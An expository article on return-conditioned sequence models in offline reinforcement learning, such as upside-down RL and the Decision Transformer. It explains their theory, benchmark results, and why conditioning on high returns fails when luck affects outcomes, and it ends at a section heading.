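# Return-conditioned sequence models and the limits of conditioning predictors on success

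## What is a return-conditioned sequence model?

A return-conditioned sequence model is a neural network that predicts an agent's next action from the agent's situation and the total reward the agent went on to collect. The network learns from records of past attempts, both good and bad. To use it, a person enters a high reward and carries out the action the network predicts. The best-known examples are upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) and the Decision Transformer (2021). Both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring reward. They predict what an agent that obtained a given reward would have done, whereas methods in this branch usually compute which action has the highest expected reward. It is an open question how often these predictions are good actions to take.

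### The basic terms, in a warehouse

Imagine a cart that makes four moves through a warehouse. It rolls forward from the dock to a fork, where the left lane holds a parcel worth 1 point and the right lane is empty. Both lanes lead into a corridor that ends at a second fork, where the right lane holds a parcel worth 2 points and the left lane is empty. The attempt ends after the cart takes one of these two lanes.

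Each place is a *state*, each move is an *action*, and the points are *rewards*. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of the states, actions and rewards in one attempt, and its *return* is the sum of those rewards. The cart has four possible trajectories. Left then right has a return of 3, right then right 2, left then left 1, and right then left 0. The warehouse is a *deterministic* environment because the state and action together fix what happens next. If a parcel were sometimes missing from its shelf, the environment would be *stochastic*.

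A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose a driver tosses a fair coin at both forks. The *expected return* of this policy, its return averaged over chance, is 1.5 points, with half a point from the first fork and one point from the second. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state onward. Under the coin-tossing policy, the value V is 1.5 at the first fork and 1 at the second. The value of taking a particular action in a state is usually written Q. Going left at the first fork brings 1 point at once and an average of 1 more later, so its Q is 2, while going right has a Q of 1. The *advantage* of an action is its Q minus the V of the state, so going left has an advantage of half a point.

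In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has the driver's log but not the cart, so it cannot try a route that the log lacks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the field as reinforcement learning from previously collected data, with no further collection. The policy that produced the log is called the *behaviour policy*.

One way to use the log is *imitation*. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the driver's action from the state. If the driver chose actions by tossing a coin, the network learns to choose at random too and earns 1.5 points.

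*Dynamic programming* works backwards from the end instead. The best move at the second fork is worth 2, so the corridor is worth 2 as well. At the first fork, left is then worth 1 + 2 = 3 and right is worth 0 + 2 = 2, so the cart should go left. In a deterministic environment the rule behind this is

$$Q(s,a) = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Researchers call one application of the rule a Bellman backup, and Q-learning applies it over and over to recorded moves. The maximum in the formula is the place where optimization happens: a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q is an expected-return maximizer, provided the Q values are right.

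Neural networks often get these value estimates wrong. The training target for each estimate is partly another estimate, so errors spread, and offline training includes no new attempts that could correct the network when it overrates an action. Offline methods therefore tend to be pessimistic. For example, *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) explains that Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method usually compared with return-conditioned models in experiments, learns a deliberately low estimate of its current policy's value.

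### Reward as an input

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed to stop predicting reward. A Q function takes an action as input and outputs a predicted reward. Schmidhuber's model instead takes a desired reward and a time limit as input and outputs an action. The inputs act as commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time".

Such a network can train on experience that has already been recorded, because every stretch of it is a correct example of how to get the reward it got. A cart that went left twice and earned only 1 point did badly at collecting parcels, but its record correctly shows how to earn 1 point. Each pair of start and end times in a record gives one such example, and Schmidhuber estimates that a single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million.

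Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built the first working version. What they call the behaviour function gives the probability of an action $a$ in state $s$ when the command asks for return $d^r$ within $d^h$ steps. If states and actions are few, it is a matter of counting:

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

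The denominator is the number of recorded stretches that started in $s$, lasted $d^h$ steps and earned $d^r$, and the numerator is the number of those that began with $a$. For the cart at the first fork, with three moves to go, a command of 3 points gives left, 2 gives right, 1 gives left and 0 gives right. If several actions have led to the same return, the probability is split among them in proportion to how often each did.

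Counting fails when no stretch of the log fits the command, which is nearly always the case in a large environment. So Srivastava and colleagues trained a network to approximate the counts. They picked a random step in a random episode, computed the total reward and number of steps from there to the end, and adjusted the network towards the action the agent had taken at that step. When given a command, the agent takes an action, subtracts the reward it received from the desired return and one step from the time limit, and repeats the process with the updated command. The agent also gathered its own data in rounds, with commands set somewhat above its best results so far.

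Srivastava and colleagues quote Barto and Dietterich, who considered in 2004 whether reinforcement learning could become supervised learning (training on examples with known right answers) and concluded: "In general, there is no way to do this." A reward indicates how well an action turned out, but not which action would have been best. Upside-down reinforcement learning avoids this objection by changing the goal to training agents that follow commands. Srivastava and colleagues state that the method does not formally maximize expected return.

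Over 20 runs per task, upside-down reinforcement learning clearly beat two standard algorithms on a video-game task called TakeCover. On a simulated moon landing it matched one of them and trailed the other, and it was much slower than the conventional algorithms to balance a double pendulum. When Srivastava and colleagues withheld all reward until the last step of an episode, the conventional algorithms became unstable or very slow, or failed outright, while upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance. They also checked whether the command made a difference after training. On the moon landing, desired and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98, so a single network could follow a range of policies, including poor ones.

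Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, arrived at nearly the same design in the same month. They argued that a mediocre attempt is optimal supervision for a mediocre policy. They tried labelling each action with either the return that followed it or its estimated advantage. The advantage version did substantially better on every benchmark, but it is less simple because it needs a learned value function, and it still clearly trailed the best reinforcement learning methods. On fixed offline data, the version with plain returns did no better than behaviour cloning, which gave readers in 2019 little reason to expect much from return-conditioning offline.

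### The Decision Transformer step by step

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) got much better offline results by treating a trajectory like a sentence. It used a transformer, the network architecture behind modern language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items so far. These items are called tokens.

The first step is to label the log. Each moment in a trajectory receives its *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

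$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

For the cart's best route the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 2, and the labels are as follows.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dock | forward | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | first fork | left | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | corridor | forward | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | second fork | right | 2 | 2 |

The second step is to join the return-to-go labels, states and actions into one sequence: 3, dock, forward, 3, first fork, left, 2, corridor, forward, 2, second fork, right. Each return-to-go comes before its action, so the network has the reward still to come as input when it predicts what the agent did.

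The network is then trained by ordinary supervised learning. It reads a window of recent steps (20 for most of the simulated robots, 30 or 50 for Atari games) and predicts the action at each one. Chen and colleagues did not need it to predict states or returns.

To use the trained network, someone has to choose a *target return*. If the target is 3 at the dock, the network predicts forward, the reward is 0, and the target stays at 3. At the first fork the network predicts left, the cart collects 1 point, and the target drops to 2. The target stays at 2 through the corridor, and at the second fork the network predicts right. If the target at the dock were 1, the same network would send the cart left at both forks, and the cart would miss the bigger parcel.

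It is hard to predict what the model would do with a target of 10, because no trajectory in the log has that return and training doesn't determine how the model responds to it. People still use such targets. For the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, Chen and colleagues set targets of about five times the highest return in the data. For the robots, they mostly based targets on expert performance.

The model can also generate the target return itself. In one small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 random walks over a 20-node graph and let it generate the return tokens, with a weighting that favoured high returns. Its routes to the goal were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% of them did not appear in the training walks.

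This procedure uses no Bellman backup or maximum over actions. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this is why their model can do without the pessimism of CQL, because optimizing a learned value function tends to exploit its errors and the Decision Transformer has no such function. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents the method as return-conditioned sequence modelling in place of a learned Bellman backup.

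### Searching over predicted futures

The Trajectory Transformer appeared in the same month but chooses actions differently. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) trained a transformer to predict the states, actions, rewards and returns-to-go in a trajectory. The model plans with beam search, a procedure from language processing, and isn't given a target return. At each step, the search extends several candidate sequences and keeps those with the highest predicted reward so far plus predicted return-to-go.

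In the warehouse, the Trajectory Transformer would generate possible futures from the dock, and its search would pick the one with the highest return, which is the path through left and right with a total of 3. The search takes this maximum outside the network, which still predicts what tends to happen in the data. Because the candidate actions also come from the network, the search mostly stays with actions that the behaviour policy might have taken. The search is slow, and choosing one action could take several seconds.

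On AntMaze, Janner and colleagues also replaced the predicted return-to-go with a Q function from dynamic programming. In these tasks, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. Few or no recorded trajectories cover the whole route, so a good policy has to combine parts of different ones, which researchers call *stitching*. Guided by the Q function, the search averaged 84.0 out of 100. The method that supplied the Q function scored 63.2 by itself, and the Decision Transformer scored 11.8.

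### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer mainly on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. They reported average scores over nine locomotion datasets of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning.

Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from its original paper. The Decision Transformer's lead over CQL disappears in the table that Janner and colleagues give for the same nine robot-and-dataset combinations, using the second release of D4RL. There, CQL averages 77.6, the Decision Transformer still averages 74.7, and the better Trajectory Transformer variant averages 78.9. The sequence models seem to have matched dynamic programming on these tasks, which was still surprising given how much of its machinery they leave out.

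On Atari, Chen and colleagues trained on 1% of a learning agent's recorded play and scaled the scores so that 100 matched a professional human player. The Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on Breakout against 211.1 for CQL, though with a spread of 97.5 over only three runs. It was slightly behind CQL on Pong, 106.1 to 111.9, and far behind on Qbert, 15.1 to 104.2. On Seaquest, both methods were close to random play.

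The Decision Transformer did best where reward comes late. In the Key-to-Door task, the agent must pick up a key in the first room to get any reward in the third. After training on 10,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. When Chen and colleagues moved all the reward in one locomotion dataset to the final step, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3. CQL uses dynamic programming, which passes value back one step at a time, whereas return-to-go labels include the final result at every step.

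These results may simply come from the model copying the best attempts in the log. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by running behaviour cloning on only the top 10% of the data. Over eight robot datasets, this averaged 56.7, compared with 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. In Key-to-Door, cloning the successful episodes gave a 95.1% success rate. On Atari, cloning the top 10% did worse than the Decision Transformer, scoring 2.5 on Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that when data are scarce, the network still learns something about the game from the poor attempts, so filtering them out loses useful information.

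### How much of this needs a transformer?

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) reran the comparison with about the simplest network available, which has two layers and takes only the current state and the desired outcome as input. The desired outcome was either a return or a goal, such as a location in the maze. The averages for the paper's three D4RL suites are below.

| Method | Locomotion (12 datasets) | AntMaze (6) | Kitchen (3) |
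|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 39.6 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| Cloning of the best attempts | 56.2 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.0 | 19.8 | – |
| Two-layer network, given a return | 54.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| Two-layer network, given a goal | – | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| CQL, rerun | 63.0 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| CQL, as published | – | 50.6 | 48.2 |

On locomotion, replacing the transformer with a two-layer network lowers the score by 2.3 points, while removing the return input lowers it by about 15. On AntMaze and Kitchen (a robot arm that must finish several household subtasks), the big differences come from what the network is conditioned on, and a goal works far better than a return in both. The comparison somewhat favors goals, because whoever supplies one must already know where the reward lies. As the two CQL rows show, Emmons and colleagues could not reproduce the published CQL scores with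 open-source code, so differences of a few points between papers mean very little.

The two-layer network worked best when it was wider than the networks common in reinforcement learning, presumably because it has to store a policy for every possible target, not only the best one. Srivastava and colleagues had found that joining the command to the state gave very inconsistent results, and they used layers in which the command multiplies other signals, so that it would almost certainly affect the network's output. Earlier attempts may have lacked the necessary size and regularization (measures against overfitting).

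Emmons and colleagues also tested how the network's return changes with its target. One dataset mixes the logs of a mediocre walking policy and an expert one. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70 and a target of 110 produced about 105, with no returns in between. The network reproduced one policy or the other. Chen and colleagues, in contrast, found that returns changed smoothly with the target on several tasks. The difference is probably due to *return coverage*, meaning how often the target return occurs in the training data. Chen and colleagues' robot data for that test came from an agent's whole learning history, so it presumably held returns of many sizes.

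So when the network is given a robot's full state, most of the performance comes from the conditioning and little from the transformer. This does not hold for Atari, which Emmons and colleagues did not test. When Chen and colleagues cut the Decision Transformer's window to a single step, its score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout. They guess that a longer history lets the network identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing.

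Almost all of these tests use deterministic or nearly deterministic environments, which favours the method. *You Can't Count on Luck* points out that earlier offline work relied mainly on deterministic environments such as robotics and locomotion, and that the Atari games are nearly deterministic. The warehouse is also deterministic, so a route that returned 3 points once will return 3 points every time. Where luck contributes to the return, a high return in the log is weaker evidence that the actions were good. The method's inventors knew about this problem. Srivastava and colleagues warn that in stochastic environments a recorded success only shows that certain actions *can* fulfil a command, and Schmidhuber had already suggested training on estimates of expected reward in such environments, instead of the reward the agent happened to receive.

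## Which policy does conditioning on a return produce?

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the Decision Transformer "simply outputs the optimal actions". Benchmark scores can't show whether this is right, because a low score may come from the method or from a badly trained network. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues separate these two causes by first assuming perfect training, with unlimited logged data and a network that can represent any policy.

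The training loss is then lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the log. So a perfect network outputs $P_\beta(a \mid s, g)$, where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $g$ is the return still to come. The counting formula of Srivastava and colleagues gives the same share if the time limit is dropped.

### The formula

Bayes' rule splits this probability into parts:

$$P_\beta(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

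The first factor, $\beta(a \mid s)$, is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The numerator is the probability of the return $g$ when $a$ is taken in $s$ and the behaviour policy is followed afterwards. The denominator is the probability of $g$ from $s$, averaged over the behaviour policy's actions. It is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities sum to 1. If returns vary continuously, any exact value has probability zero, and the same formula holds with probability densities, as in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

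In a variant of the warehouse example, the first fork also has a middle lane. It holds a parcel worth 3 points, and the attempt ends there. A new driver goes left 60% of the time, down the middle 10% and right 30%, and still tosses a fair coin at the second fork. The target return is 3.

| Lane | How often the driver takes it | How often a return of 3 follows | Product | Divided by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
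| Left | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Middle | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The products add up to 0.4, the overall share of attempts that return 3. The right lane's product is zero because that lane leads to 2 points at most. A cart that goes left can always reach 3 points by turning right later. The left lane still gets only 0.5 because the formula depends on what the driver did after each action, and the driver turned right only half the time.

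### What the formula does to actions

Suppose a fourth lane has a parcel worth 10 points, and the driver has never entered it. Its first factor is zero, so its probability stays zero for every target that occurs in the log. Repeating the procedure on new data from the conditioned policy would not help. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, study a closely related update and show that an action that starts with zero probability stays at zero in every round. A real network may give the fourth lane some small probability, but that comes from how the network generalizes, and the log contains no data to check it against. The restriction also has a benefit, since Q-learning tends to overrate untried actions.

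Conditioning on a return still favors actions that were common in the data. The middle lane is the surest way to 3 points in the driver's log, yet the model goes left three times as often because the driver went left six times as often. The numerator can't exceed 1, so an action's new probability is at most $\beta(a \mid s)$ divided by $P_\beta(g \mid s)$. The middle lane has reached this limit at 0.1/0.4. If half of all attempts hit the target, an action that the driver takes 1% of the time can rise to at most 2%. A rarer target allows a bigger change.

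Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, measured how much this matters for models conditioned on goals. They trained a second network by plain behaviour cloning and divided the conditioned probability by the cloned one, which leaves only the fraction in the formula. They used this ratio to reweight the policy that had collected data for the goal. The median gain was 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, and about 149% when they skewed the actions in the data. They suspect that existing benchmarks are accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform.

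The formula rescales the behaviour policy's action probabilities without taking a maximum over actions. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two slot-machine arms that pay off with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If the behaviour policy pulls each arm half the time, the policy conditioned on a payoff pulls them 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the way to the 0.505 achieved by always pulling the better arm.

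One could instead always take the model's most probable action, which Schmidhuber allows as an alternative to sampling one. In Russo's example, this would pick the better arm, but only because the behaviour policy had no preference between the arms. If the behaviour policy had pulled the worse arm 60% of the time, the conditioned policy would still pull it 59.5% of the time, so taking the most probable action would mean always choosing the worse arm.

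For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the Decision Transformer outputs a single action instead of a distribution. Chen and colleagues train it with squared error, which is lowest at the average of the matching actions. In Schmidhuber's example of how this can go wrong, an agent has passed an obstacle equally often on the left (action 0) and on the right (action 1), for the same high reward. When conditioned on that reward, the network outputs 0.5 and steers the agent into the obstacle.

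Any improvement over the driver must come from how the target is chosen, because if targets were drawn at random with the same frequencies as returns in the log, the model would act exactly like the driver. At the first fork, 40% of attempts return 3, and the model goes left 75% of the time when given that target. Another 30% return 1, and with that target it always goes left. It always goes right for the remaining returns, 2 and 0. The model therefore goes left with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, the same as the driver. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves the same identity for models that infer an action from what happened next, and concludes that such models identify the action that went with an outcome. That action can differ from the one most likely to bring the outcome about.

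All the improvement therefore has to come from the choice of target. Kumar and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2019, starting from the problem of maximizing return while staying close to the data. Their solution leaves the distribution of trajectories for any given return unchanged and only shifts the distribution of targets towards high returns.

### Exact returns, thresholds and successes

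The formula works for any event that an attempt can satisfy, and the choice of event changes the policy a lot. The table below uses the same driver and three lanes. The last column shows the average return if the model also applies the condition at the second fork, where its input includes what the cart has already collected.

| Condition | Left | Middle | Right | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
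| None (the driver) | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1.80 |
| Return of exactly 3 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Return of exactly 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |
| Return of at least 2 | 55% | 18% | 27% | 2.73 |
| "Success", with probability return/3 | 67% | 17% | 17% | 2.50 |

The Decision Transformer and upside-down reinforcement learning normally condition on an exact return, so exceeding the target counts as missing it. For example, a model with a target of exactly 2 always goes right, even though the driver's log has two ways to earn 3.

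Conditioning on a threshold gives equal weight to every attempt that meets it. Chen and colleagues did this in their baseline, which cloned the top 10% of attempts. Schmidhuber proposed building the threshold into the commands. A switch in the input changes "get this much reward" to "get more than this much", and the network trains on old records with the desired reward set to half, three quarters or seven eighths of what the agent earned. In the table, a threshold of 2 does worse than an exact target of 3 because it mixes attempts that returned 2 with those that returned 3.

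The third kind of event is a yes-or-no success, such as a correct answer or an open door. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, then a return of exactly 1, a return of at least 1 and a success are all the same event. The formula also becomes simpler. The probability of success after an action is now the action's expected return, Q, and the probability of success from the state is V:

$$P_\beta(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \beta(a \mid s)\left(1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

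Here $A$ is the advantage. An action that the behaviour policy already takes becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and Russo uses this to derive a guarantee of improvement. When conditioning on an exact return, the change in probability need not match the sign of the advantage, because an action can be the most likely to earn exactly 2 points and still have a low average return.

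A threshold turns every return into a success or a failure, so the Q/V form still applies. But Q is then the probability of crossing the threshold, which may rank actions differently from the expected return. Russo calls this a proxy for the real objective. He also shows how to keep the real objective (last row of the table). He scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then randomly labels each attempt a success with probability equal to its scaled return. Any policy's success rate then equals its expected scaled return. Brun and Sun instead apply the Q/V weights directly to ordinary rewards. They point out that the result is no longer a conditional distribution, so it isn't what a model would learn by predicting actions from outcomes.

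### When the conditioned policy is optimal

For exact returns, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the policy comes close to its target under some conditions. An attempt lasts $H$ steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and $f(s)$ is the target in state $s$. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the behaviour policy's attempts earn exactly the target.
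- Near determinism: at each step, the reward or the next state departs from a fixed rule with probability at most $\epsilon$. The starting state can still be random.
- A consistent target: the target falls by each reward received, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$. The Decision Transformer already does this subtraction.

If $J$ is the expected return of the conditioned policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

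The left side is the average shortfall, the target return minus the return the policy gets. In a deterministic environment $\epsilon$ is zero, so the policy achieves the target return. If the target is also the best return possible from each starting state, and the data cover it, the policy is optimal. In this case the sentence in Chen and colleagues' abstract is true. In a nearly deterministic environment, some target produces a policy that falls short of the optimal one by at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 3)H^2$.

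In the deterministic case, the conditioned policy earns its target return. *You Can't Count on Luck* notes that an action sequence that reached a goal once will reach it again. Although the model chooses one action at a time, it can't stray into a state from which the target is out of reach, because the formula gives an action positive probability only if someone took it and then earned the rest of the target. The next state is therefore one from which the remaining target can still be earned, and the same holds at every step until nothing remains to be earned.

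The algebra also shows how often the policy follows each route. The probability of a whole action sequence is a product of Bayes formulas, one for each step. With no chance in the environment, the probability of earning the target after an action equals the probability of earning the remaining target from the next state. Each numerator therefore cancels the denominator of the next step, which leaves

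$$P(a_1, \dots, a_H \mid s_1) = \frac{\prod_t \beta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_\beta(g = f(s_1) \mid s_1)}$$

for sequences that hit the target, and zero for all others. The policy is the driver's own behaviour with the misses removed. In the warehouse, the driver goes left and then right in 30% of attempts, 40% of attempts return 3, and the model takes that route 30/40 = 75% of the time.

When the environment is slightly random, the cancellation is only approximate. The bound includes $1/\alpha$ because rare targets can be misleading. If one attempt in a hundred reaches the target, and flukes also happen about once in a hundred attempts, every success in the log may be a fluke. For a task of 10 steps in which a tenth of the attempts hit the target, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 limits the shortfall to 1.2 points out of 10. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the bound is 12 points, which guarantees nothing. For a task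 of 1,000 steps with the same coverage, $\epsilon$ has to be below about 1 in 12,000 for the bound to guarantee anything. The bound cannot be tightened much in general, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct small random problems in which the shortfall is as large as the bound, up to a constant factor.

The optimal case also requires knowing the right target. In a deterministic environment, a target that is too low produces exactly that low return. A target above every return in the data makes the formula zero divided by zero, so it defines no policy. A low target does less harm when it is used as a threshold. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a similar bound for cloning the top attempts, and in a deterministic environment that policy earns at least the threshold. Dynamic programming can find the best policy without a target, a nearly deterministic environment, or a log in which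 somebody has already earned the best return. That last requirement can be very hard to meet in long tasks.

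## Why does asking for a high return fail when luck matters?

The guarantee for return-conditioned models weakens quickly once chance affects the outcome. The main example in *You Can't Count on Luck* shows why with an agent that chooses once among three options. The large gamble wins 5 points or loses 15, with equal probability. The small gamble wins 1 point or loses 6, also with equal probability. The safe option always gives 1 point. The averages are −5, −2.5 and 1, so the agent should always take the safe option.

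### A sure point and two bad gambles

Suppose the log holds 600 attempts and the behaviour policy chose each option 200 times. The safe option returned 1 point all 200 times, and the small gamble returned 1 point about 100 times. So 300 attempts have a return of 1, and a third of them are small gambles. A model with a target return of 1 therefore takes the small gamble a third of the time, and its average return is

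$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 \approx -0.17$$

The agent loses points on average, although it could have had 1 point every time. The other targets in the log are worse.

| Target return | What the model does | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always the large gamble | −5.00 |
| 1 | Small gamble 1/3, safe option 2/3 | −0.17 |
| −6 | Always the small gamble | −2.50 |
| −15 | Always the large gamble | −5.00 |
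| None (copying the log) | Each option 1/3 | −2.17 |

The highest target gives the lowest average return. Only the large gamble ever returned 5 points, so a model given that target always takes the gamble and does worse on average than the random behaviour in the log. The targets 5 and −15 produce the same policy, because both returns come from the same action.

A target return selects attempts by their outcome, regardless of how much luck was involved. The 300 attempts that returned 1 point include 100 small gambles, all of which won. The network also trains on the 100 small gambles that lost 6 points, but these are labeled −6, so they don't affect the policy for a target of 1. No policy could produce those 300 attempts in the real environment, because none can make the small gamble win every time. *ACT* (2023), which proposes a modified Decision Transformer, calls the result "blind optimism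 about the dynamics".

A winning small gamble is therefore a poor example of how to earn 1 point, since copying it loses 6 points half the time. The size of that loss doesn't affect the model's choices. If the small gamble lost 6,000 points instead, just as many attempts would return 1 point, so the model would still gamble a third of the time, and its average return would fall to about −999. A Q function, by contrast, averages over all 200 small gambles, including the losses, and gives the action a value of −2.5. Dynamic programming can therefore find the best action from the same log.

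More data can't fix the model's error, because the error would remain even if the model learned the exact frequencies. With 600 million attempts, a third of those that returned 1 point would still be small gambles, and a larger network would only reproduce that fraction more precisely.

Changing how the model uses the target doesn't reliably help either. Conditioning on a return of at least 1 point also admits the 100 large gambles that won, and the average drops to about −1.38. Cloning the top 10% of attempts is even worse, because a sixth of all attempts returned 5 points and so the top tenth consists entirely of large gambles. Always taking the most probable action at a target of 1 gives the right answer here. But, as in Russo's slot-machine example, it fails if the behaviour policy favours the worse action too strongly, which here means choosing the small gamble more than twice as often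 as the safe option.

### Rare luck can be enough

Both gambles are coin tosses, but asking for a high return can also fail in an almost deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a return of $1-\epsilon$, and the other gives 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time, and the target return is 1.

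Let $\epsilon$ be 0.01. The safe action always gives a return of 0.99, so the policy conditioned on a return of 1 never takes it. It always takes the other action, which averages 0.01. The policy therefore loses 0.98 of a possible 0.99, even though chance changes the outcome in only one of every hundred attempts. This loss is consistent with the general guarantee. A return of 1 occurs in only 0.5% of attempts, and with return coverage that low, the bound allows a shortfall of about 2, which is more than the maximum return of 1.

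A better target would solve this problem. With a target of 0.99, the policy always takes the safe action, and with a target of "at least 0.99", it does so about 99% of the time. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example in which no target works. The only possible returns are 0 and 1. A good action succeeds 99% of the time, but the behaviour policy takes it only 1% of the time. Otherwise it takes a bad action, which succeeds 1% of the time.

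Each action then produces successes in 0.99% of all attempts. Conditioned on success, the policy takes each action half the time and succeeds in half of its attempts, whereas always taking the good action would succeed in 99%. With a target of 0, it almost always takes the bad action. The policy conditioned on success is still far better than the behaviour policy, which succeeds only about 2% of the time. Luck therefore does not always make conditioning harmful, but it can leave the policy far from the best one.

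When returns vary continuously, a higher target shifts the model towards actions with more variable results. Suppose a steady lane in the warehouse earns 10 points on average with a standard deviation of 1, and an erratic lane earns 5 on average with a standard deviation of 3. Returns in both lanes follow a bell curve, and the driver uses each lane equally often. With a target of 10, the model chooses the steady lane 92% of the time. This falls to 54% at 13 and 8% at 14, although the steady lane earns twice as much on average. A return of 14 is four standard deviations above the average in the steady lane but three in the erratic one, so nearly all the attempts with that return used the erratic lane.

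*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes asking for a high return as choosing actions with a high upper tail instead of a high expectation. This makes the common practice of setting targets at or above the best return in the data risky, because luck is likely to have contributed most to the best returns.

In tasks with several steps, bad luck causes another problem. Suppose that in the original warehouse, with its two forks, the 1-point parcel in the left lane is sometimes missing. A cart with a target of 3 goes left, finds nothing and keeps its target of 3, since it has no reward to subtract. It then reaches the second fork, where no cart has ever earned more than 2 points from there on. The formula for the conditioned policy is undefined here, so the cart does whatever the network predicts for a target that never occurred at that fork in its training data.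 It would be sensible to lower the target to 2, but the standard procedure changes the target only when a reward arrives.

### When a target can be met reliably

*You Can't Count on Luck* also gives a general condition, its Theorem 2.1. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory and $I(\tau)$ the feature of it that the model conditions on, such as its return. A goal $z$ is a value of that feature, for example a return of 3. The goal is *consistently achievable* if the conditioned policy meets it in every attempt. For any goal that occurs in the data, the theorem states that this holds if and only if

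$$P_\beta(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P_\beta(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau)=z)$$

The left side is the probability that the environment moves to state $s_t$ after a given history of states and actions. The right side is the same probability, counting only attempts that went on to meet the goal. The two are equal if knowing that an attempt met its goal gives no information about how the environment's chance events turned out.

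In the gambling example, the payoff counts as part of the next state. The probability of winning after a small gamble is 50%, but among the small gambles that returned 1 point, it is 100%. Because these probabilities differ, a return of 1 is not consistently achievable. In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state has only one possible next state, so both probabilities equal 1 and every return in the data is consistently achievable.

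The equality is enough because the conditioned policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as the attempts that met the goal. If the environment also responds with the same probabilities as it did in those attempts, the new attempts follow the same distribution as the successful ones, so they will all meet the goal too.

The "only if" half is too strong as written. Suppose chance sends the cart into one of two corridors, and each has a parcel in its right lane. The driver turns right 90% of the time in the north corridor and 10% of the time in the south corridor. An attempt that collected the parcel probably went through the north corridor, so meeting the goal is evidence about which corridor chance picked, and the equality fails. But a cart conditioned on collecting the parcel turns right in both corridors and gets it every time. A consistently achievable goal requires only that knowing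 an attempt met the goal doesn't *rule out* any chance event that could happen after the actions the policy takes. In the gambling example, a return of 1 rules out the loss, so the theorem is correct there.

The theorem is also about whether the agent gets the return it was asked for, which is separate from whether it acts well. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the only available action gives a return of 1 with a small probability. An agent asked for a return of 1 will nearly always miss it, but the target does no harm because the agent has no alternative. Conversely, a return of 0 may be achievable and still be a bad target.

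One way to meet this requirement is to condition on something that luck does not affect, such as the average return of similar behaviour. *You Can't Count on Luck* builds a method called ESPER on this idea. Its experiments also give some direct support to the theorem. The researchers trained several agents on the gambling task, each conditioned on a different learned label for the trajectories. Agents performed worse when their labels helped a separate network predict the outcomes of the gambles.

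### Tests on three games of chance

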